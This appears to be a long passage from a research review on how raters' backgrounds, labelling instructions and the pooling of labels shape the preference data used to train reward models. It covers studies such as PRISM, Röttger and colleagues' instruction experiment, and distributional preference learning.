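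The variation within countries is also partly chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two main value scales. Excluding the ordinary answers left a typical American with only five or six choices, or fewer than three per scale. If people with no relevant values picked at random among the other three answers, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would centre on "balanced", as the real scores did. Researchers could separate lasting tastes from chance by checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half.

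Ordinary answers rarely offer such a choice of values. When 21 models answered the same prompts normally, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

A real difference between groups almost disappears from the labels when the answers are so alike. Suppose 70% of religious raters and 30% of secular raters would choose a spiritual reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" if they saw one. If only 15% of the answer sets contain such a reply, the two groups will choose one 10.5% and 4.5% of the time, a gap of six points. If 60% of the sets contain one, the gap is 24 points.

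### Real differences that predict individuals badly

Groups can differ on average even when group membership predicts individual choices poorly. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 choose answer A. With 1,000 raters in each group, chance would typically move the 20-point gap by only about two points, so the difference is certainly real. But guessing each rater's choice from their group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Group membership explains 4% of the variance in choices, close to the 5% that Saakyan and colleagues found for strictness.

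Knowing a rater's group often doesn't help predict which response they will choose. If two groups are the same size, and 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 choose A, the best guess for every rater is A. That guess is right 75% of the time, whether or not the rater's group is known.

A rater's own earlier choices can predict the next one much better than the rater's group does. If every rater in the first example had a preference that never changed, one earlier choice would predict the next perfectly, while the group would still predict it only 60% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which demographic labels predicted a rater's judgements less well than the rater's past labels or stated values did.

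Some studies find little difference even between group averages. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read scenarios and chose the better of two actions, with ten raters per scenario. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. This task resembles preference labelling more closely than safety rating does. But most raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and two groups with the same overall rate can still disagree about individual scenarios.

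The choice of raters matters even when a rater's background only weakly predicts their individual labels. Suppose the public is half group 1 and half group 2 from the first example, so it is evenly divided between A and B. If 90% of a developer's raters come from group 1, 58% of the labels will favour A, and the reward model will learn a preference that the public doesn't have.

Kirk and colleagues simulated a simple version of this with PRISM's American participants. They let samples of 100 people choose a model for everyone, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Samples of men tended to choose models that served the population less well than those representative samples chose. Samples of White people did slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite in only 45% of the comparisons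 where it appeared, usually against three others.

Demographic traits may predict poorly because they are only a rough guide to what people value. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat them as a way to define and check a population, and warn against assuming that a group has a single viewpoint. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, instead group labels by the reasons raters give for them. Their method predicted labels better than existing methods did. But it predicts each label using the rater's reason for that label, which often reveals the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that reasons and labels are related than that a developer could predict a new rater's choices.

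### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Developers who can't recruit enough raters from a group sometimes ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a profile such as "woman" or "Black". The researchers then scored how closely each model's distribution of ratings matched that of real raters from the group, with 1 being a perfect match.

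In models trained to follow instructions, the profiles had almost no effect on average, but they moved the models closer to White raters and men and further from Asian raters, Black raters and women. The shift away was largest for Black raters, at 0.033 overall and 0.074 for offensiveness, and it reached 0.087 for offensiveness among Black women. In versions of the models without instruction training, the profiles moved the models closer to every group.

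The next table shows why the profiles failed on offensiveness. The numbers are differences in average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far real raters were from the overall average | How far the profile moved instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

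Black raters found the texts about a fifth of a point more offensive than average on the five-point scale, but the models exaggerated the difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models overestimated how offensive women found the texts.

A profile can also bring a model's ratings closer to human ratings without capturing how the group it describes differs. The models generally rated texts as less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings, which narrowed the gap. But fewer than half of the profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed.

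Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict the majority verdict in each cultural quadrant. The models didn't consistently do better than a rule that always answered "unsafe" on the one text dataset with raters from all four quadrants. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four models' labels were consistently further from the labels of some demographic groups than from those of others.

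Background may still affect human labels, but these failures show that a model's representation of a group is a poor substitute for its members. This is a reason to recruit real raters where group differences matter.

### What would settle the question for ordinary prompts

Most studies of background use material chosen to provoke disagreement. In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot. PRISM asked raters to talk about values or controversial topics in four of every six conversations, and *PLURAL* (2026) points out that Community Alignment also asked raters for prompts about their values. The YouGov survey is the main exception, and reanalyzing it would be the easiest next step.

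The survey produced about 300,000 choices, or roughly 1,000 per country for most sets of answers. That is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between two countries on a single prompt. The new analysis would keep the ordinary Llama answers and predict held-out choices, first from each answer's overall popularity, then adding the person's country, age, gender and education, and finally adding that person's other choices. If demographics improve the predictions only a little but a person's other choices improve them a lot, tastes differ mainly between individuals. If neither improves them much, most of the variation within countries is noise.

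To find out how a rater's background affects the labels, researchers would need new pairs of answers to everyday requests. Some pairs would differ only in the values they express, some only in whether a local fact is right, and some only in formatting. Raters in several countries would judge the same pairs. They would judge some pairs twice to show how consistent they are, since this limits how well any prediction can be expected to match them. Half the raters would see a note explaining the local fact. If judgments differ between countries only among raters who didn't see the note, the difference came from what raters knew.

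The same people would also write their own requests, and raters in the other countries would judge the answers to those too. If ratings differ between countries when people judge answers to their own requests but match when they judge answers to the same requests, the difference comes from what people ask. A developer could then correct for it by balancing the topics, without training a separate model for each country.

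## How instructions change the labels

The developer's instructions partly determine how much a rater's background affects a label. A French Catholic and an American atheist may choose differently between the two answers about abortion when asked for their personal opinions, but will probably choose the same one when told to prefer the answer that takes no side.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to write instructions. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply somebody else's rule, whatever they think of it, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content policy.

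When raters disagree about a prescriptive label, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix both. Disagreement about a descriptive label may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and there is no rule to check it against. Röttger and colleagues mainly warn developers against failing to choose between the two approaches, because the resulting labels neither capture the range of raters' opinions nor reflect a single standard. They reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and couldn't clearly place two of them in either category. Raters for one of the two were given a list of criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion.

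### The same posts under three sets of instructions

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group made the same decision using only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

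| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa is low in the opinion group because most labels fell into the same category. Judging by the figures, about 80% of them did, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 67% of the time. If every post were equally hard, each rater would have sided with the majority about 85% of the time when giving an opinion and 97% when using the guidelines.

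The detailed guidelines seem to have raised agreement, since a short definition did not. But the published prompts show that only the group with guidelines was also told to disregard personal feelings, so the guidelines may not explain the whole increase. Röttger and colleagues also chose posts that had split three earlier raters two to one, which left agreement more room to rise than it would have on ordinary posts.

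Agreement also doesn't fully measure the effect of instructions. Guidelines that match the majority's opinion could raise agreement without changing the majority label on any post. Instructions can also change how people label posts without making them agree more. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Roß, Rist and colleagues, 2016) found that people who read a definition of hate speech moved their own opinions partly towards it, but their ratings were no more reliable than those of people who hadn't read it.

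### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

By these definitions, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were mostly prescriptive. OpenAI chose raters who tended to agree with its researchers and guided them on hard cases. In its hiring test, applicants also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of seven. Anthropic's instructions for its early assistant were mostly descriptive, and largely left crowdworkers to decide what was helpful or harmful.

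One of the test questions that Ouyang and colleagues discuss shows how the labels could differ. A user asks what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Consider these two answers:

- **Answer A** says that the pumpkin will almost certainly burst.
- **Answer B** says that the result is hard to predict, because it depends on the cannonball's weight, the pumpkin's material and other factors, and that the pumpkin might crack, fall over or be obliterated.

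OpenAI wanted its raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, so a conscientious rater might well have chosen B. An Anthropic crowdworker, who was free to decide what was helpful, would more likely have chosen A. No one has shown this pair to both groups, but InstructGPT's reply resembled B.

OpenAI changed its own instructions in a way that could also reverse a label. It told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests of the model. Suppose a tenant asks how to fight an eviction, and one answer is brief and accurate, while the other explains every step and drafts a letter but links to a court form that doesn't exist. A rater could reasonably choose the longer answer for the training data and the shorter one in the final tests. The later instructions allowed raters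 to forgive a small inaccuracy in a much more helpful answer, but not on high-stakes subjects, and OpenAI listed legal advice as one.

Anthropic's crowdworkers might also have chosen the longer answer. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts, and found that they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. OpenAI's training labels for this pair could therefore be closer to Anthropic's labels than to OpenAI's own test labels.

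Comparing the two companies can't show how much the instructions mattered, because their raters, prompts and models also differed. It is also unclear what OpenAI gained from its hiring test, since the raters who had not taken it agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had.

### Teaching raters a rule

Experiments with simple games can isolate the effect of instructions because the experimenters decide what counts as success. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a driving game and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. In a typical version, the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

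Two sensible ways to compare paths in this game are by the score so far and by the highest final score still possible. Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from its destination. On path A, it makes two moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a score of −1. On path B, it makes two moves in the right direction, for a score of −2. Path A has the higher score so far, but the vehicle can still finish with 46 points after path B, compared with 43 after path A.

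Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. In the first, they displayed the relevant number next to each path without telling anyone to use it. In the second, they taught people the rule, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows the share of choices that followed the intended rule.

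| Change | Intended rule | Without the change | With the change | Raters in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | 39 to 42 |
| Number on screen | Possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% | 42 to 43 |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 10 |
| Training | Possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% | 10 |
| New question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | 9 |
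| New question | Possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% | 9 |

Showing people a number changed their choices by 20 to 27 percentage points, which suggests that a rating screen can influence people as an instruction would, even when it contains no advice. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for one of the rules. In a later version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question designed to promote one rule significantly moved people towards a different rule. Developers therefore can't assume that rewording a question will change labels as they intend.

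Raters could follow a rule without agreeing with it. In the training experiment, some people learned to choose by the score so far. Afterward, they rated how often they agreed with that rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Their average was 4.2, near the midpoint, yet three quarters of their choices followed the rule. Many of those labels therefore didn't reflect the raters' own opinions.

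Raters can also agree with a rule but fail to apply it. In another experiment, people learned one of the rules in the driving game and then judged paths in a space game with different scoring. Training people to judge by the score so far raised the share of choices that followed that rule from 60% to 86%. Training people to judge by the possible final score left the share at 73%, although they agreed with this rule more (6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8). The people trained in the final-score rule also reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is the reason, but untrained people already followed the rule most of the time, which left less room for improvement.

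Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the results. The percentages also don't apply to chatbots, because chatbot raters usually compare single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between such rules largely disappear in that case. Still, the results make it plausible that a paid rater would apply a developer's rule about balanced answers while only half agreeing with it.

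### What raters expect the trained system to do

Developers can change labels without stating any rule, by changing what raters believe about the system being trained. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Arriving by the cliff road earns 10 points, arriving by the inland road earns 6, and falling off the cliff loses 50. A rater who thinks the trained car would fall 2% of the time on the cliff road should prefer that road, because it averages 8.8 points. If the rater thinks the car would fall 10% of the time, the cliff road averages only 4 points, so the rater should prefer the inland road.

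In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's choices depend on such beliefs. They randomly divided participants into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing two legal drives, one faster and one more cautious.

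People who watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who watched the safe drive did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash will have made the more cautious choices about 66% of the time. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

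It is less certain that beliefs about the car caused the difference, because watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues point out that participants who had watched the crash also wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities. But the question had asked about the car, so their comments can't rule out a general fear of accidents.

Dandekar and colleagues also excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing quality checks, and removed 8 more at random to leave 46 in each group. They then used only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. If the crash video changed which answers people felt sure about, this selection could have created or hidden some of the difference.

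If raters do choose this way, their mistakes about the system can make it worse. In a simplified setting where labels follow the raters' beliefs without error, Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging the long-run value of an action by $\delta$ lowers the trained system's expected total reward by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement.

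They also simulated raters training an agent to cross a small grid with cliffs. When the agent had perfect control, it averaged 7.9 points if the raters knew this and 3.5 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.4 if the raters knew and −8.5 if they assumed perfect control. But when 10% of its moves were random, the agent did better if the raters assumed perfect control (3.1 points) than if they knew the truth (1.5).

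Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the current system's behavior before labeling begins. They warn that a developer could choose misleading examples to get the labels it wants.

### What OpenAI's contractors are told now

Much of what is known about recent instructions comes from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several answers. According to one of OpenAI's guides, an excellent answer addresses the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI also trains contractors to discourage flattery and any answer in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

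These instructions are meant to be prescriptive, but the rater still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate. If two contractors disagree about an answer, their written summaries may show that they had different ideas of what the user wanted. Contractors also sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, including where the user may live. The InstructGPT raters did not have this context.

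Some labels don't reflect the contractors' own judgement. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and all of them said workers must not use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for it, and one of the three admitted using it. OpenAI's projects have reviewers who look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words or work finished very quickly. A document for these reviewers bans AI detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which hires such contractors, confirmed that it removes people who use AI for their tasks.

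A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Such labels contain neither the rater's preference nor the developer's. The interviews can't show how common any of this is. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands were caught using AI, but that could be a small share of the group.

The effect of letting an AI choose depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, checked several labelling methods against verified human labels. On uncontroversial comparisons, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, and AI alone did so 75% of the time. On subjective comparisons, the figures were 76% and 63%. If a tenth of raters secretly let an AI decide, agreement on subjective comparisons would fall only from 76% to about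 75%. But the paper also found that different language models have strong biases as raters, so their errors could all favour the same kind of answer.

### Where written rules run out

Developers also publish general standards for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Röttger and colleagues consider visibility an advantage of prescriptive labelling, because people can read the standard and object to it. But a public document doesn't include everything raters are told, and outsiders can't easily check how closely the raters' private instructions follow it.

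Even a very long rulebook leaves gaps. Facebook's moderators had about 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues note that detailed legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. They also cite a 2019 study in which instructions aimed at racial bias in hate speech labels reduced that bias but didn't remove it.

Rules might often fail to settle a comparison. Suppose raters judge answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and that each quality is independently and equally likely to favour answer A, answer B or neither. Of the 27 possible combinations, 14 (52%) give a clear choice, because at least one quality favours an answer and none favours the other. In 12 (44%), the qualities conflict, and in the remaining one, no quality favours either answer. Real qualities tend to agree more often than this, because a false answer is often unhelpful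 too, but conflicts will still be common on difficult requests.

Developers can add rules for resolving conflicts, but these also require judgement. For example, OpenAI's exception for the final tests depended on whether an answer was "much more helpful" and only "slightly less" truthful or harmless, and two careful raters could disagree about both. OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a descriptive question, so the hardest comparisons still depended on the rater's own preference, even under OpenAI's detailed rules.

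The training data don't usually show which labels were decided in this way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that preference datasets seldom let raters say they prefer neither answer, because that response seems uninformative. But if raters must choose when the rules favour neither answer, their labels look the same as those the rules decided. Developers could distinguish the two by asking raters to record which rule decided their choice, or that none did.

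### When an AI applies the rule

A developer can also let a language model apply the written rule. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used an AI's judgements for harmlessness.

This doesn't remove discretion. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) asked an AI judge whether answers were harmful. The prompt told the judge to consider, for example, whether an answer gave sensitive advice "without modesty or care", and to use its "overall judgement". The AI therefore had to decide what counts as modest, as a human rater would have. For another task, the paper asked the judge to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote. So an AI can do either kind of labelling, although in the descriptive kind it is guessing other people's opinions.

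If a developer uses one AI judge for every comparison, the labels may be very consistent because the same model applies the word "modesty" each time. That consistency isn't evidence that people would interpret the word the same way. The developer also loses the usual sign that a guideline is unclear, which is disagreement between human raters.

More detailed instructions helped Röttger and colleagues' raters, but they may not help an AI judge. *AIR* (2025) compared ways of instructing AI judges while keeping the prompts and answers the same, and recommends asking for a simple score from 0 to 9 rather than giving detailed guidelines. The two results are compatible because *AIR* measured how well the labels worked for training models, while Röttger and colleagues measured how much their raters agreed.

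People can still influence an AI's labels by guiding it with their own. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human guidance raised the AI's agreement with verified labels on subjective comparisons from 63% to 77%, about the same as people achieved without AI. Adding examples retrieved for each case raised it to 84%. These figures suggest that a written instruction alone left out much of what the human raters were judging, but they don't prove that the guided AI was right more often, because the verified labels are only a standard for comparison.

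### Varying raters and instructions together

None of these experiments changed both the raters and the instructions and measured the effect of each. To find out which matters more, researchers would recruit people with different backgrounds and randomly assign them to different instructions, then have everyone judge the same pairs of answers. If rater $u$ judges pair $i$ under instructions $k$, the log odds of choosing A over B are

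$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \mu_i + a_{ik} + b_{iu} + c_{iuk}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for that pair, $a_{ik}$ is the effect of the instructions, and $b_{iu}$ is the effect of the rater. The last term, $c_{iuk}$, allows the effect of the instructions to differ between raters. Raters would judge some pairs twice under the same instructions, so researchers could separate these effects from random changes of mind.

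A study of how instructions change labels would need at least three sets of instructions. Under the first, people would give their personal opinion. The other two would be equally detailed guides with instructions to prefer opposite answers, such as balanced answers to moral questions in one and clear positions in the other. If researchers used only one guide and it matched what people already thought, they might wrongly conclude that instructions hardly matter. Such a match may explain why training people to use the possible final score had so little effect in the driving game.

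The next table gives invented results for the two answers about abortion. Each figure is the share of raters who choose the balanced answer.

| Raters | Personal opinion | Guide that favours balance |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 95% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 93% |

On average, the guide raises the share by 39 points, and belonging to group 1 instead of group 2 raises it by 16. Neither average describes what a developer would see in practice, because the gap between the groups is 30 points when people give their own opinion and only 2 when they follow the guide. The averages therefore don't show that instructions matter more than twice as much as background. With 100 raters in each of the four cells, chance would typically move the 28-point drop in the gap by about 7.5 points, so this is enough raters to detect a change this large on a single pair.

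Röttger and colleagues released their labels, and each of their groups had ten men and ten women. If the release identifies each rater's gender, the data might allow a rough first test of whether men and women differed less under the detailed guidelines than when giving their opinions. Ten men and ten women per group are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

The full experiment should also include pairs that neither guide covers. If people from different backgrounds agree on the pairs their guide covers but disagree on the rest, then a developer's rules replace the raters' values only where the rules give an answer. Giving an AI judge the same guides would show whose choices it resembles on the pairs they don't cover.

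## What of the raters and the instructions reaches the trained model

A rater's background and a developer's instructions can both change a label, but the training data usually includes neither, so the reward model gives each answer a single score. Training can then cancel out some of the raters' preferences and exaggerate others.

### Pooling labels as an election

Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of whether abortion is wrong. Answer A argues that it is not wrong, answer B sets out both sides, and answer C declines to discuss it. Sixty percent of the raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Every rater is perfectly consistent, and the developer collects many comparisons of each pair without recording who made them.

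| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Average | Best-fitting Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A reward model can score answer B highest even when a majority of raters prefers answer A to each of the other answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

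The result follows from the loss function. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ when it is compared once with each rival, and the right side is its actual number of wins. If the scores predicted too few wins, raising $r_a$ would lower the loss. An answer with more wins therefore ends up with a higher score.

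Reinforcement learning can make a model almost always give one answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the other. If the language model was equally likely to give A or B before this training and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the best model according to these scores gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

B may well be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But its lead depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B. The rule also rewards tactical voting. If more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would score highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

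The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning it is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need the information and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. The mention is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of students would choose the answer without it, so a reward model would score the answer that includes it 1.39 lower.

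Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone. They also show that the ordinary method ranks answers correctly if raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Pooling raters' comparisons is therefore riskiest when some answers divide people much more than others.

### Detecting conflicting instructions

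Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the predicted chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means, called $r^2$, summarises this for a whole dataset.

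They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mix helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions without any information about which set applied to each row.

The instructions also had a large effect on ordinary reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these models on pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

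When each answer was instead scored by the bottom 1% of its range, one version of the distributional method scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both sets.

Scores can range widely because raters hold opposing values, follow different rules, or find the answer hard to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues count all of these, along with random errors, as hidden context. The range doesn't distinguish between them, so a developer still has to read the answers to find the cause.

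### Models trained on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's judgements reach a finished model. It uses ratings from 1,095 people, nearly all in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which made 27,375 ratings in all. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

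Ali and colleagues express the differences between groups as percentage changes in odds. For example, they report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. The last column of the table makes these changes easier to picture by giving the share of one group that would reach or exceed a rating that half of the comparison group would reach or exceed.

| Group | Comparison group | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Share, if 50% in the comparison group |
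|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

These are the seven significant results from 70 comparisons. All have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

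The participants rated answers one at a time, so to train models with DPO, Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and treated the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. Since each person rated only five answers, the two ratings in a pair may often come from different people, and a good answer could have the lower rating because its rater was strict.

They trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. GPT-4o-mini marked emotional awareness as either present or absent, so each of these two gaps means that about five more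 answers in a hundred showed it. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

So something specific to each group seemed to reach the models, but the emotional awareness results are hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. A habit of giving high ratings should mostly cancel out when ratings are converted to preference pairs, so the groups may have differed over which answers deserved the highest ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be closer to liberal and White participants' views of emotional awareness. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but nobody asked Black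 or conservative participants to judge the models trained on their ratings.

The gaps were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people, so this consistency doesn't show that a new sample of women and men would produce the same gap.

The choice of question also had a limited effect. Training on the emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083, and training on the toxicity ratings raised it by 0.068, a difference that could be due to chance. Both also lowered toxicity, though training on the toxicity ratings lowered it more. When Ali and colleagues combined the two sets of pairs, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.243 to 0.159, which suggests that pooling answers to different questions can weaken the effect of training.

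### Keeping disagreement or taking the majority

On average, three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues tried several ways of handling these disagreements before training on the toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
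| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as much data as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity discards most of the answers.

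Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping all of them, even though averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer and loses individual views. Most of the benefit may therefore come from more precise information about how toxic each answer seemed to people overall. The test measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the finished model kept any minority opinions.

Toxicity also fell more with finer scales, by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. Ali and colleagues made the coarser scales by merging points on the original one, and they left neutral ratings out of the yes-or-no version. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after people have given it, and people asked a yes-or-no question from the start might have answered differently.

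### Whose opinions reward models favour

Another way to look for raters' opinions is to put survey questions to a finished reward model. Elle (2025) did this in *Reward Model Perspectives* with seven open reward models, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the conversations in PRISM. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the responses of a population. Elle then compared these percentages with the responses of real groups, using a measure of alignment on which 1 is a perfect match.

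The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order on the survey questions, with an average correlation of 0.67. They aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

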